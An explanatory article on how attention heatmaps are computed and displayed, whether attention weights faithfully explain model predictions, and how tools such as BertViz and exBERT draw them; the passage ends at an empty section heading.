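# Attention heatmaps and whether attention weights explain what a model does

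## What does an attention heatmap show?

An attention heatmap shows the attention weights that a neural network computes while producing its output. The network processes its input in pieces, such as words or parts of words in a text, or patches in an image. It represents each piece as a vector, a list of numbers that it revises repeatedly. At certain steps, it revises one piece's vector by mixing in information from the others. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how large a share each of them contributes. The heatmap shows larger weights in darker colours.

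People often read attention heatmaps as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue against this reading. They show a heatmap of a film review that a classifier scored as negative, with "waste" highlighted in "what a waste of time", and caution against concluding that the word was largely responsible for the score. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged much of their case in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The question is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). Mondal and Jagtap (2026) observe in *In Transformer We Trust?* that people still use attention weights to debug and analyse their models. Judging the dispute requires knowing what the weights are applied to, which fairly simple arithmetic can show.

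### Tokens, layers and heads

Most heatmaps today come from transformers, the kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are mostly whole words but sometimes fragments. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the language model BERT using data in which about 8% of words were split into several tokens. To map attention between words, they summed the weights going to a split word's fragments and averaged the weights going out from them, so that the weights from each word still added up to 1. A heatmap labelled with whole words may therefore already have been processed.

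Each token starts with a vector that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, where positions exchange information, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A residual connection adds the output of each part to the vector that part received, so each position keeps its earlier content. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

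Above the first layer, the heatmap column labelled "film" stands for the word's position, not the word alone. The vector at that position is a running sum that includes information from other tokens, added by the attention layers below (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026).

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The base-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 heatmaps for every input. The large BERT produces 384, as *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) points out. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model by current standards, produces 672, because it has 28 layers with 24 sets of attention weights in each. A single heatmap in a paper or on a slide is usually one that someone selected from all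 those the model produced for that input.

Some of the tokens on the axes are not part of the original text. BERT requires a [CLS] token at the start of every input and a [SEP] token at the end, plus another [SEP] between the texts if there are two. These special tokens have no linguistic features of their own, as *exBERT* (2019) notes, but they take part in the computation like any other token. When BERT is used as a classifier, a final layer computes the answer from the last vector at [CLS]. Many heads also put a lot of their attention weight on [SEP].

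### From scores to weights

An attention head multiplies each position's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likens the key to an index that shows what kind of information is present, while the value carries the information itself. The head compares queries with keys to set the attention weights, which determine how much of each value passes through.

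For the position $i$ that the head is updating, and each position $j$ that it may draw on, the computation is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of a query and a key, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in each vector, limits the size of the scores. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are too small to learn from. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to 1. A heatmap displays only these attention weights, $\alpha_{ij}$.

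The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The output matrix turns this sum into a vector that fits the residual stream, and the model adds that vector to the stream at position $i$. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the same equation for a head in a present-day language model.

The range of positions $j$ depends on the model. In BERT, $j$ covers the whole input. Models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. Half of a GPT-2 heatmap is therefore blank, regardless of the text.

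To say that one position "attends to" another means only that the weight between them is large.

### One row of a heatmap

For example, the input might be "The film dragged [SEP]", with [CLS] left out to keep the arithmetic short. When one head updates the position "dragged", it might compute scores of 0.5, 1.0, 0 and 2.5 for the four tokens in order.

| | The | film | dragged | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
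| Score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| $e$ to the power of the score | 1.65 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 12.18 |
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Cell in the heatmap | faint | light | faint | dark |

The exponentials add up to 17.55, and dividing each by that total gives the weights (which sum to 0.99 because of rounding). In a heatmap, these weights form a single row labeled "dragged" on the left, with four cells, the last much darker than the rest. Software that draws lines instead of cells would show one thick line from "dragged" to [SEP] and three thin ones to the other tokens.

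The softmax exaggerates differences between scores. The score for [SEP] is only 1.5 above the score for "film", yet its weight is about four and a half times as large. The weights are also shares of a total, so each depends on what else is in the row. Removing [SEP] from the sum and leaving the other scores unchanged would raise the weight on "film" from 0.15 to 0.51, although nothing about "film" or "dragged" would have changed. Since the shares must add up to 1, the head always has to attend to something.

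This row shows only what "dragged" receives from each token. A separate row, with its own scores, shows what [SEP] receives. A token may therefore draw heavily on a neighbour that draws almost nothing from it.

The row leaves out a good deal, most importantly the value vectors. The head multiplies [SEP]'s value vector by 0.69, and if that vector is close to zero, so is the product, however dark the cell. The weight of 0.06 that "dragged" has on itself is misleading too, because the residual connection carries the position's earlier vector forward in full, whatever the head does. The row is also only one of four in this head's heatmap. If the model is the base-sized BERT, it has 143 other heads, and even four tokens would give 2,304 weights in total. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which has no attention weights to draw. The row also doesn't show whether the model took the sentence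 for praise or for a complaint.

### The recurrent classifier

Much of the 2019 dispute concerned a simpler machine. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network: it goes through a text one token at a time and computes a hidden state at each step from the current token and the previous hidden state. One pass runs forwards and another backwards, so the hidden state at each word carries traces of the text on both sides. On top sits a single attention layer, and after that the output. In Jain and Wallace's notation,

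$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight, $\theta$ the parameters of the output layer and $\sigma$ the function that turns the result into a prediction.

The weights come from a softmax over scores here as well, though the scores usually come from a small neural network instead of a dot product. Jain and Wallace tried both methods and got comparable results. In question answering, the query is a representation of the question. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that when the input is a single text, nothing supplies a query, so the model either learns a fixed one or uses none.

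| | BiLSTM with attention | Transformer (BERT, base size) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for one input | One per word | 144 grids, each with a row for every token |
| What they multiply | The hidden states | Value vectors, which each head computes separately |
| What follows | The output layer | The output matrix, the residual sum, the feed-forward network, then further layers |
| Ways around the weights | None after the recurrent network | The residual connection |

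The BiLSTM gives each word one weight, so a display can colour the words directly, as in the film review. The BiLSTM is also the more favourable case for using attention as an explanation, because everything the output layer receives has passed through that one weighted sum, and no later layer can undo it. In a 12-layer transformer, whatever a weight in layer 3 contributes is processed by nine more layers.

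The weight on "waste" multiplies the hidden state at "waste", which the recurrent network has already mixed with information from the surrounding words. Bastings and Filippova object more generally that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, where the representations may already contain information from other inputs. A word with a weight near zero could still affect the prediction through its neighbours' hidden states.

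### Three questions for one picture

When people disagree about whether heatmaps are informative, they are often asking different things of them.

An attention heatmap shows exactly where a head reads from, since it plots the weights the model used. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. This is undisputed, provided "word" means the vector at that word's position.

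The value and output matrices determine what an attention head passes on, and the heatmap does not show them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to move information from is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes the result. Two heads could therefore have identical heatmaps but add quite different things to the residual stream.

Most people looking at the film review want to know why the model gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether high attention weights on certain parts of the input "lead the model to make its prediction", and thought that earlier work had left this causal question largely unanswered. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish between displaying attention, which mainly shows what the model attended to, and removing a head and running the model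 again, which shows what would have happened without it. The question is also usually about one decision. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, call an account of a single decision a local explanation and an account of the model's overall behaviour a global one. They find that the debate has mostly been about local explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation of why a model produced an output can be good. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would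 have distrusted one that seemed odd.

The colour on "waste" looks plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the network, which readers can't determine from the review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. By contrast, the row for "dragged" looks implausible, since few readers would accept [SEP] as a reason for anything, but it accurately records where that head read from.

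The disagreement is therefore partly about which standard to apply. Jain and Wallace ask whether attention weights are faithful, meaning whether they show why a model made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a merely plausible explanation can still be useful, and that attention gives at least a partial view of the model's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method can be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees, so a method could be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

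## Why were attention displays taken as explanations?

People first plotted attention weights for machine translation, where anyone who reads both languages can check the plot. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that translated English into French. Earlier networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a vector for every source word and used attention weights to compute a new weighted sum of these vectors for each French word it produced. The attention layer was meant to improve the translations, and the plots were a by-product. The layer raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

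Each picture was a grid with English words along one side, French words along the other and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal, since the two languages mostly share a word order, but they left it where the order differed. For "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then moved back one word at a time.

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the weights matched intuition about which words correspond. They also wrote that the grids show which source positions were more important for generating each word. That second claim is about the network, and knowing that "zone" translates "Area" doesn't establish that the network relied on "Area" to produce "zone". Even for finding corresponding words, Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 comparison by Ding, Xu and Koehn in which saliency methods, which score each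 input by its effect on the output, gave better alignments than attention.

### From translation to hospital records

In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues applied the method to photographs. Their network wrote a caption one word at a time, and for each word it weighted the 196 cells of a 14 by 14 grid over the image. To display the weights, they enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph as a white glow. The image regions behind neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so the glow is less precise than it looks.

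"Show, Attend and Tell" claimed that the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability" and corresponded very strongly with human intuition. It also claimed that they gave some idea of why the network made mistakes. For one photograph, one version of the network wrote about a woman holding a donut, and another wrote about a woman holding a clock. A map can show where the weight fell when the second version wrote "clock", which helps if the network was using the wrong part of the picture. But if the weight fell on the donut, the map doesn't explain why the network took it for a clock.

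Text classifiers came next. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) described a network that weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the document. They displayed both sets of weights as shading and claimed that the network selected informative words and sentences. In medicine, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) described a model in *RETAIN* that weights a patient's past visits and the diagnoses and other variables recorded at each. They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and called it clinically interpretable. They said it mimicked physicians by reading the record in reverse, so that recent visits were likely to get more attention.

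A bilingual reader can check an attention display for translation because they know which words correspond. These displays could not be checked that way, because nobody knows in advance which words a classifier should use. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) therefore used expert opinion. Its model, CAML, assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes, and for each code it can display the four-word snippet with the most attention. A physician looked at 100 predicted codes, with snippets from CAML and three other methods, and selected every snippet that adequately explained the code. The physician knew what each code meant but not how any of the models chose it, so the test measured plausibility. Even so, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes an extended version of CAML as intended to produce its own *faithful*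 explanations.

Vaswani and colleagues were more cautious in the 2017 transformer paper. They mentioned in one sentence that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit, and put their pictures in an appendix. One shows several heads linking "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Another shows two heads "apparently involved" in working out what "its" refers to, with sharply focused weights for that word. In the captions, they claim that the heads perform different tasks and seem to follow sentence structure, but they don't claim to explain a translation.

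By 2019 the stronger reading was common. Jain and Wallace summarized it with a quote from a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption that heavily weighted inputs were responsible for the output. They added that one of them had also presented attention as a source of interpretability.

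### Why the displays persuaded people

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility for the output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) describe the implied explanation as a ranking, in which an item with more attention than another mattered more to the output. The early papers encouraged this reading. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the same weight both as the probability that two words correspond and as a reflection of "importance".

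Attention weights are shares of a mixture, and the network may use a lot of that mixture or hardly any. In the version of their captioning network that used ordinary weighted sums, Xu and colleagues multiplied the whole sum by a gate, a number the network computed afresh for each word. If the gate is close to zero, the image contributes almost nothing to the next word, yet the weights still sum to 1 and the map looks just as definite. The researchers found that adding the gate made the weights emphasise objects more. They also trained the network with a penalty that encouraged it to spread its attention evenly over the image in the course of a caption. The appearance of the maps therefore depended on these choices as well as on what each word required.

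Attention weights are also attractive because they are part of the network's computation. Some other explanation methods fit a simpler model to imitate the network, and the imitation may be wrong. An attention weight does multiply a vector inside the network, but so do millions of other numbers, and few people would offer one of those as the reason for a decision. Attention stands out because it gives one number per input, which is the format people want an explanation in, a match that Bastings and Filippova call a "coincidence".

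Convenience probably explains much of the popularity of attention displays, but it is a weak argument for them. Attention weights are available as soon as the model has run, whereas a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input, also needs a backward pass. That pass takes one line of code in a standard framework and is still very efficient.

The selection of examples also helped make attention displays look like explanations. Bahdanau and colleagues were fairly careful to avoid picking favorable examples. One of their four grids showed an arbitrary sentence, and they drew the other three at random, but only from sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary. The network translated sentences without unknown words much better than the rest. The transformer paper's examples all come from the fifth of six layers.

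In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a less selective sample of attention maps. They sorted about 400 of BERT's maps by hand into five types and trained a classifier to sort many more. Depending on the task, between 32% and 61% of the maps had an irregular pattern that might reflect the structure of the sentence, and they stress that this is an upper bound on the share that does. The rest showed stripes (mostly on special tokens), diagonals (from attending to neighbouring words), mixtures of the two, or blocks covering a whole sentence.

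Finally, the highlighted words are often ones that a person would have picked, such as "waste" in the film review. This is probably the most persuasive feature, but readers are judging the highlights by their own idea of which words matter, and those may not be the words the model relied on. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, trace the appeal to an assumption behind attention, that the output depends on a small but unknown part of the input. They formalized this for a type of classification task in which the assumption holds. Even there, training sometimes produced models that were accurate but failed their test of interpretability, although methods that encourage sparse weights helped.

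Attention weights were still being read as explanations after researchers had disputed that interpretation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights "a direct indication" of which data are most important to the model, but shortly afterwards urges researchers to be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from them.

### Do models attend where people look?

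The word "attention" suggests a resemblance to human attention, and the early papers used that comparison. Xu and colleagues introduce their method by discussing the human visual system and describe the network as learning to "fix its gaze" on objects. Kadem and Zheng list the apparent similarity to human reading among the reasons attention seemed interpretable.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether models attend to the same parts of an image as people do. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the regions someone would need to see to answer it. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 question-image pairs. A second group answered questions from the partly sharpened images and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs, so the maps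 captured most of what people needed.

For each question, they ranked the cells of a 14 by 14 grid once by human attention and once by the model's attention, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Compared with the human maps | All maps | Without centre-biased maps |
|---|---|---|
| Best attention model | 0.26 | 0.11 |
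| Saliency map that ignores the question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Another person | 0.62 | not reported |

The models did worse than a saliency map that predicts where people look when they view a picture with no question in mind. That comparison favors the saliency map, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture and the things they ask about are often there too. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that resembled a central blob, the best model did better than the saliency map. Its weights did reflect something about the question, though a correlation of 0.11 is weak.

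The models' maps may still have been faithful. If a network answers from the background, a faithful map should highlight the background, even if that looks wrong to people. People can also often answer a question from several parts of an image, so the human map isn't the only correct one. The experiment undermines the expectation, created by the name "attention", that a trained network will attend where a person would. Das and colleagues point out that the models learned their weights only to improve their answers, and call it "simply fortuitous" that some of the maps are interpretable.

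### Attention heads that follow grammar

Better evidence that attention weights mean something came from BERT, which learned from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words and judging whether one passage followed another. Clark and colleagues tested how well each of its 144 attention heads identified grammatical links between words. For every word, they took the other word with the largest weight, ignoring special tokens, and checked the pair against human annotations of newspaper text.

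A head could score well just by attending to a fixed position, since an adjective usually comes just before its noun. They therefore compared each head with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left". Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT, using different annotated sentences and ignoring the direction of each link. As a control, they also tested a copy of the network with random parameters. The table gives the accuracy in percent of the best head for each link.

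| Link | Base BERT | Position rule | Large BERT | Position rule | Large BERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Noun and determiner ("the") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |

The result for direct objects is hard to dismiss as an effect of picking the best of many heads. Picking this way does inflate the scores, but the best of just as many heads in the random network reached only 12.9%. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links expressions referring to the same person or thing. It linked a later mention to a correct earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that matches the main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules.

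Each head is specialized, though, and none parses whole sentences well. For some links, such as those involving adjectives, the heads barely improve on the position rule. The best single head found 34.5% of all links in Clark and colleagues' data, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from individual heads' weights and found no substantial improvement over a trivial tree that branches to the right. Combining the heads recovers more of the grammar. A small classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on all the heads' weights plus word vectors reached 77%, while one that used word vectors and distances but no attention weights reached 58%.

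These matches show a consistent pattern in where a head attends, but not whether any particular prediction depends on that pattern. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. They would count a head that follows grammar as an important finding even if the model didn't always use it for a given task.

Kovaleva and colleagues found what looks like such a case. They took 473 short sentences in which annotators had marked links of meaning, such as the one between "agitated" and the person who is agitated. They excluded links between adjacent words. Two of BERT's 144 heads gave the remaining links unusually large weights. The researchers disabled heads one at a time, by making all of a head's weights equal, in versions of BERT trained further for tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases. Disabling either of the two heads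 did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, and disabling some other heads improved it by up to 1.2 percentage points.

This doesn't prove that the two heads are useless, because the tasks may not have required those links, and another head may have made up for the missing one. There is also evidence on the other side. Clark and colleagues cite work by Elena Voita and colleagues, who removed most of the heads from translation models without much loss and found that the important ones that remained tended to have identifiable functions.

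In two of Kovaleva and colleagues' tasks, the map and the experiment did agree. Both tasks involve comparing two sentences, and the disabling experiment showed that the model relied on the same pair of heads for both. The maps of those heads showed large weights on words that appeared in both sentences, which suggests that the model was comparing the sentences word by word.

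## How do BertViz, exBERT and other attention viewers work?

An attention viewer is interactive software that displays the attention weights of a chosen model on a chosen input. Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads on annotated newspaper text to find the one that links direct objects to their verbs. With a viewer, someone can type in a sentence and look for such a head by eye, which is faster. But they see only what the viewer draws, and most viewers drop, combine or rescale some of the weights.

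### From translation models to BertViz

Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, wrote a viewer for multi-head attention that year and released it with Tensor2Tensor, a library for training transformers. The viewer shows the sentence twice and draws lines from each token to the tokens a head attends to when updating it, with stronger lines for larger weights. It overlays a layer's heads in different colours, so agreement between them is easy to see, but the lines soon cover one another. One figure in the transformer paper shows only the lines from a single word.

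Jones built the viewer for translation models. In 2019 Jesse Vig created BertViz by adapting that viewer to BERT and GPT-2, which each process a single sequence, and adding two more views.

| View | What it reads | What the marks mean |
|---|---|---|
| Head view | Attention weights of one layer | Lines run from the token being updated (left) to the tokens it draws on (right). Colour identifies the head, and line weight reflects the attention weight |
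| Model view | Attention weights of every layer | One thumbnail per head, with a row for each layer |
| Neuron view | Query and key vectors of one head | Blue for positive numbers, orange for negative ones, and stronger colour for larger ones |

Vig used the head view to look for gender bias in the smallest GPT-2. The prompt began "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". GPT-2 continued the text as if "She" were the nurse and "He" were the doctor. Vig then found a head that seemed to link pronouns to people, in which "She" put a large weight on "nurse" while "He" put more on "doctor". Vig's first paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), concludes that the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender". The later *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* calls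 the head a source of potential bias. The evidence supports only this more careful claim, because Vig picked the head for showing the pattern and did not change its weights to see whether the continuation changed.

The model view helps users find heads worth a closer look. Its thumbnails are too small for the words to be legible, but they show the shape of each head's attention pattern. In paraphrase detection, where BERT reads two sentences and judges whether they mean the same thing, the useful heads are probably those that connect the sentences, and their thumbnails have a visible cross-hatched pattern. On GPT-2, the model view showed many heads putting all their weight on the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text lacks the feature it responds to, and suggested giving the model a dedicated position to absorb such attention. Someone who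 looked at only one or two heads could easily have concluded that the first word was important.

### What the neuron view adds

The head and model views show attention weights. The neuron view also shows the query and key vectors used to compute them. A "neuron" here is a single component of one of these vectors, which have 64 components in the models Vig used. When the user picks a token, the view shows its query, the key of every token it can attend to, the 64 products of matching components, their sum (the dot product) and the attention weight.

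Unlike a heatmap, the neuron view shows the individual products that add up to each dot product. A dot product of 6 might come from one product of 5 and many tiny ones, or from dozens of products of about 0.1. A heatmap would show the same cell in both cases. The neuron view shows one bright stripe in the first case, which suggests that a single component accounts for most of the score.

Vig used BertViz's neuron view to examine a GPT-2 head whose weights shrink steadily with distance, so that each token draws mostly on its recent neighbours. The query vectors were nearly identical for every token except the first, which means that the head hardly responded to the words. A few vector components accounted for most of the decline. Vig proposed that changing them could make the head attend further back for a scientific text than for a children's story. This proposal was not tested, but it is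 testable, and the heatmap alone would not have suggested it.

All of this concerns which tokens a head attends to. Both of Vig's papers list value vectors as a future addition, and BertViz's current documentation still describes only the three original views.

### Which models BertViz supports

As of October 2026, the head and model views of *BertViz* (version 1.4.1) work with most models from Hugging Face, a company whose Transformers library many researchers use to load open models. They also work with translation and summarization models such as BART and T5. For these, a menu lets the user choose whether to see the attention weights within the input, within the output or from output to input. The views can also display weights from other software if they are in the same format.

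The neuron view works only with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). It uses query and key vectors, which Hugging Face's library does not return, so Vig had to modify the code of each model. The neuron view is the most informative of the three views, but it is unavailable for newer models unless someone modifies their code too.

BertViz's documentation warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction directly, and refers people who want a more direct explanation to saliency tools. But *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, lists both BertViz and exBERT as methods for explaining individual predictions of BERT-like models.

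### exBERT and its search for similar contexts

Ben Hoover, Hendrik Strobelt and Sebastian Gehrmann built exBERT partly because they thought that reading attention patterns without knowing what the vectors contain could mislead people. Its attention view resembles BertViz's head view, with curves between two copies of the sentence. A small blue matrix beside each copy breaks the weights down by head. When the user points at a token, exBERT shows only that token's curves and lists the model's top predictions at that position.

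The user can also replace a word with BERT's [MASK] token and see how the weights change. Unlike hiding a token, which only changes the picture, masking changes the model's input and produces new weights.

exBERT's main addition is a search for similar contexts. The software first runs the model over a reference text, such as *The Wizard of Oz*, and stores the vectors at every layer. It also labels each token with its part of speech and grammatical role. When the user selects a token in a new sentence, exBERT finds the 50 tokens in the reference text with the most similar vectors. Histograms then summarize their labels, along with the labels of the tokens they attended to most.

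Users can search by the token's vector or by the output of selected heads. A head's output is the weighted sum of its value vectors, so searching by output compares the content that attention has combined, which curves and heatmaps don't show.

In one example, the researchers masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". In an early layer, the vector at the mask was most similar to those of punctuation marks and words such as "the". By layer 9, its closest matches were verbs. A search using the heads' output found verbs several layers earlier, so the heads had picked up signs of a verb before those signs dominated the token's vector.

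Another search used a head that always attends to the next word. Its heatmap is a diagonal stripe that appears to reflect only position. The first version of *exBERT* searched for outputs similar to this head's output at the word "of". In all 50 matches, the head attended to the next word. The matched words also had the same part of speech as "of", and many came before possessives such as "his" or "her". A head can thus attend to a fixed position and still pass on information about the words there.

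The researchers also looked at gender bias in GPT-2, and their result complicates Vig's. After "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences, so someone comparing only those heatmaps would have missed the reversed prediction. The researchers judged this by eye, and the difference may have arisen in lower layers. But the most likely explanation is that the heads attended to the same positions, which held different content in each sentence.

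The search covers 50 neighbours of one token at a time, and these may not be typical of the head. Hoover and colleagues recommend using the search to form hypotheses and then testing these statistically on more data. The search also takes effort to set up. According to *exBERT*'s project page, the stored vectors can fill many gigabytes, and the search works only for English. The instructions for adding a model refer to version 2.8 of Hugging Face's library, which has since reached version 5.

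### Hiding special tokens

BERT's heads often put most of their weight on [SEP] or [CLS], and GPT-2's on the first token, so the curves to these tokens can make the others hard to see. exBERT has a switch that removes the special tokens and rescales the remaining weights so that each row adds up to 1 again. The rescaling can change the apparent pattern completely. The left half of this table shows invented weights for one head, and the right half shows the same rows with [SEP] hidden and the rest rescaled.

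| Token updated | The | film | dragged | [SEP] | The (rescaled) | film (rescaled) | dragged (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| film | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| dragged | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the original weights, "dragged" attends almost entirely to [SEP], and its weight of 0.03 on "film" is among the smallest in the matrix. Rescaling raises that weight to 0.60, the largest in the matrix, so the head seems to link a verb to its subject. If the viewer hid [SEP] without rescaling, the "dragged" row would stay pale, and people would see that little of its weight went to words.

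Rescaling is reasonable for finding which of the words gets the most weight from a head. Clark and colleagues did the equivalent in their grammar test, which took the word with the highest weight, however small that weight was. But a tiny weight can still matter. If the value vector at [SEP] is close to zero, "film" may supply most of this head's output despite its weight of only 0.03. Neither the original display nor the rescaled one can show whether it does.

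### Colour scales and weak links

A colour scale raises a similar problem. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens, each gets 0.05. The whole heatmap is then pale on a scale from 0 to 1, but dark if the darkest colour stands for the largest weight in that head. Scaling each head separately makes faint patterns visible, but two heads with equally dark cells may then have very different weights. Scaling each row separately has the same effect within a head. In the example above, once [SEP] is hidden, row scaling would give the 0.03 on "film" the darkest colour even if the viewer didn't change the weights. Only a fixed scale allows comparison between heads or texts, but it leaves most cells almost white on long texts.

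Viewers that draw lines also have to deal with clutter. A 50-token sentence has 2,500 weights per head. Each weight has its own cell in a matrix, but lines cross one another. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) still preferred lines to heatmaps for text in *AttentionViz*, because they expected lines to be more readable for longer sentences. But when they drew all the lines between the patches of an image, the result was often illegible.

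The usual remedy is to leave out weak links, but viewers differ in how they choose them. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a viewer for translation models that Strobelt and Gehrmann worked on before exBERT, drops the links in the lowest quarter for each output word. AttentionViz draws the two largest weights for each token in one display and every weight above 0.1 in another. A head that spreads its weight almost evenly over 20 tokens would look inactive in the second display, because each weight is only about 0.05. In the first display it would look selective, even though the two weights drawn for each token are barely larger than the rest. Showing how much of the total weight the lines represent would prevent both mistakes.

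Shaded text has even less room, with only one number per word, so for a transformer it must either show one row of an attention matrix or combine many weights into a single number for each word. *AttViz* (2020) offers four ways of combining them and displays their spread as well as their average. The spread is useful because an average of 0.1 could come from ten weights of 0.1, or from one weight of 1 and nine of zero.

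### Averaging over heads

Averages over heads have the same ambiguity. If one of 12 heads gives a word a weight of 0.84 and the others give it none, the average is 0.07. The average is also 0.07 if all 12 heads give the word 0.07. It therefore hides that one head stands out in the first case and may be doing something specific.

People average attention maps because there are too many heads to look at individually. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, built a viewer for Wan 2.1, a model that generates video from text in a series of steps. The version they used has 30 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 360 maps for every word of the prompt at each step. The viewer opens with the average of all 360, and users can then view single layers and heads. The averages look orderly. For example, the map for "cat" covers the cat. In the individual maps, some heads focus on the main object,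 others focus on the background, and many stay flat throughout.

Combining heads can also reveal a pattern that no single head shows. For the sentence about the pub, exBERT's first version searched for matches using the output of all the heads in one layer. In 18 of the 50 matches, the most-attended token was a direct object, although no single head focused on direct objects. The researchers then tried the six heads with the most weight on "din", the object of "escape", but the matches were mostly objects of prepositions. A different pair of heads matched direct objects, along with some words such as "the". A joint pattern may well be real, because the model adds the outputs of all heads together. But it adds them after each head has applied its own value and output matrices, and a plain sum of attention weights skips that step.

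### One input or many

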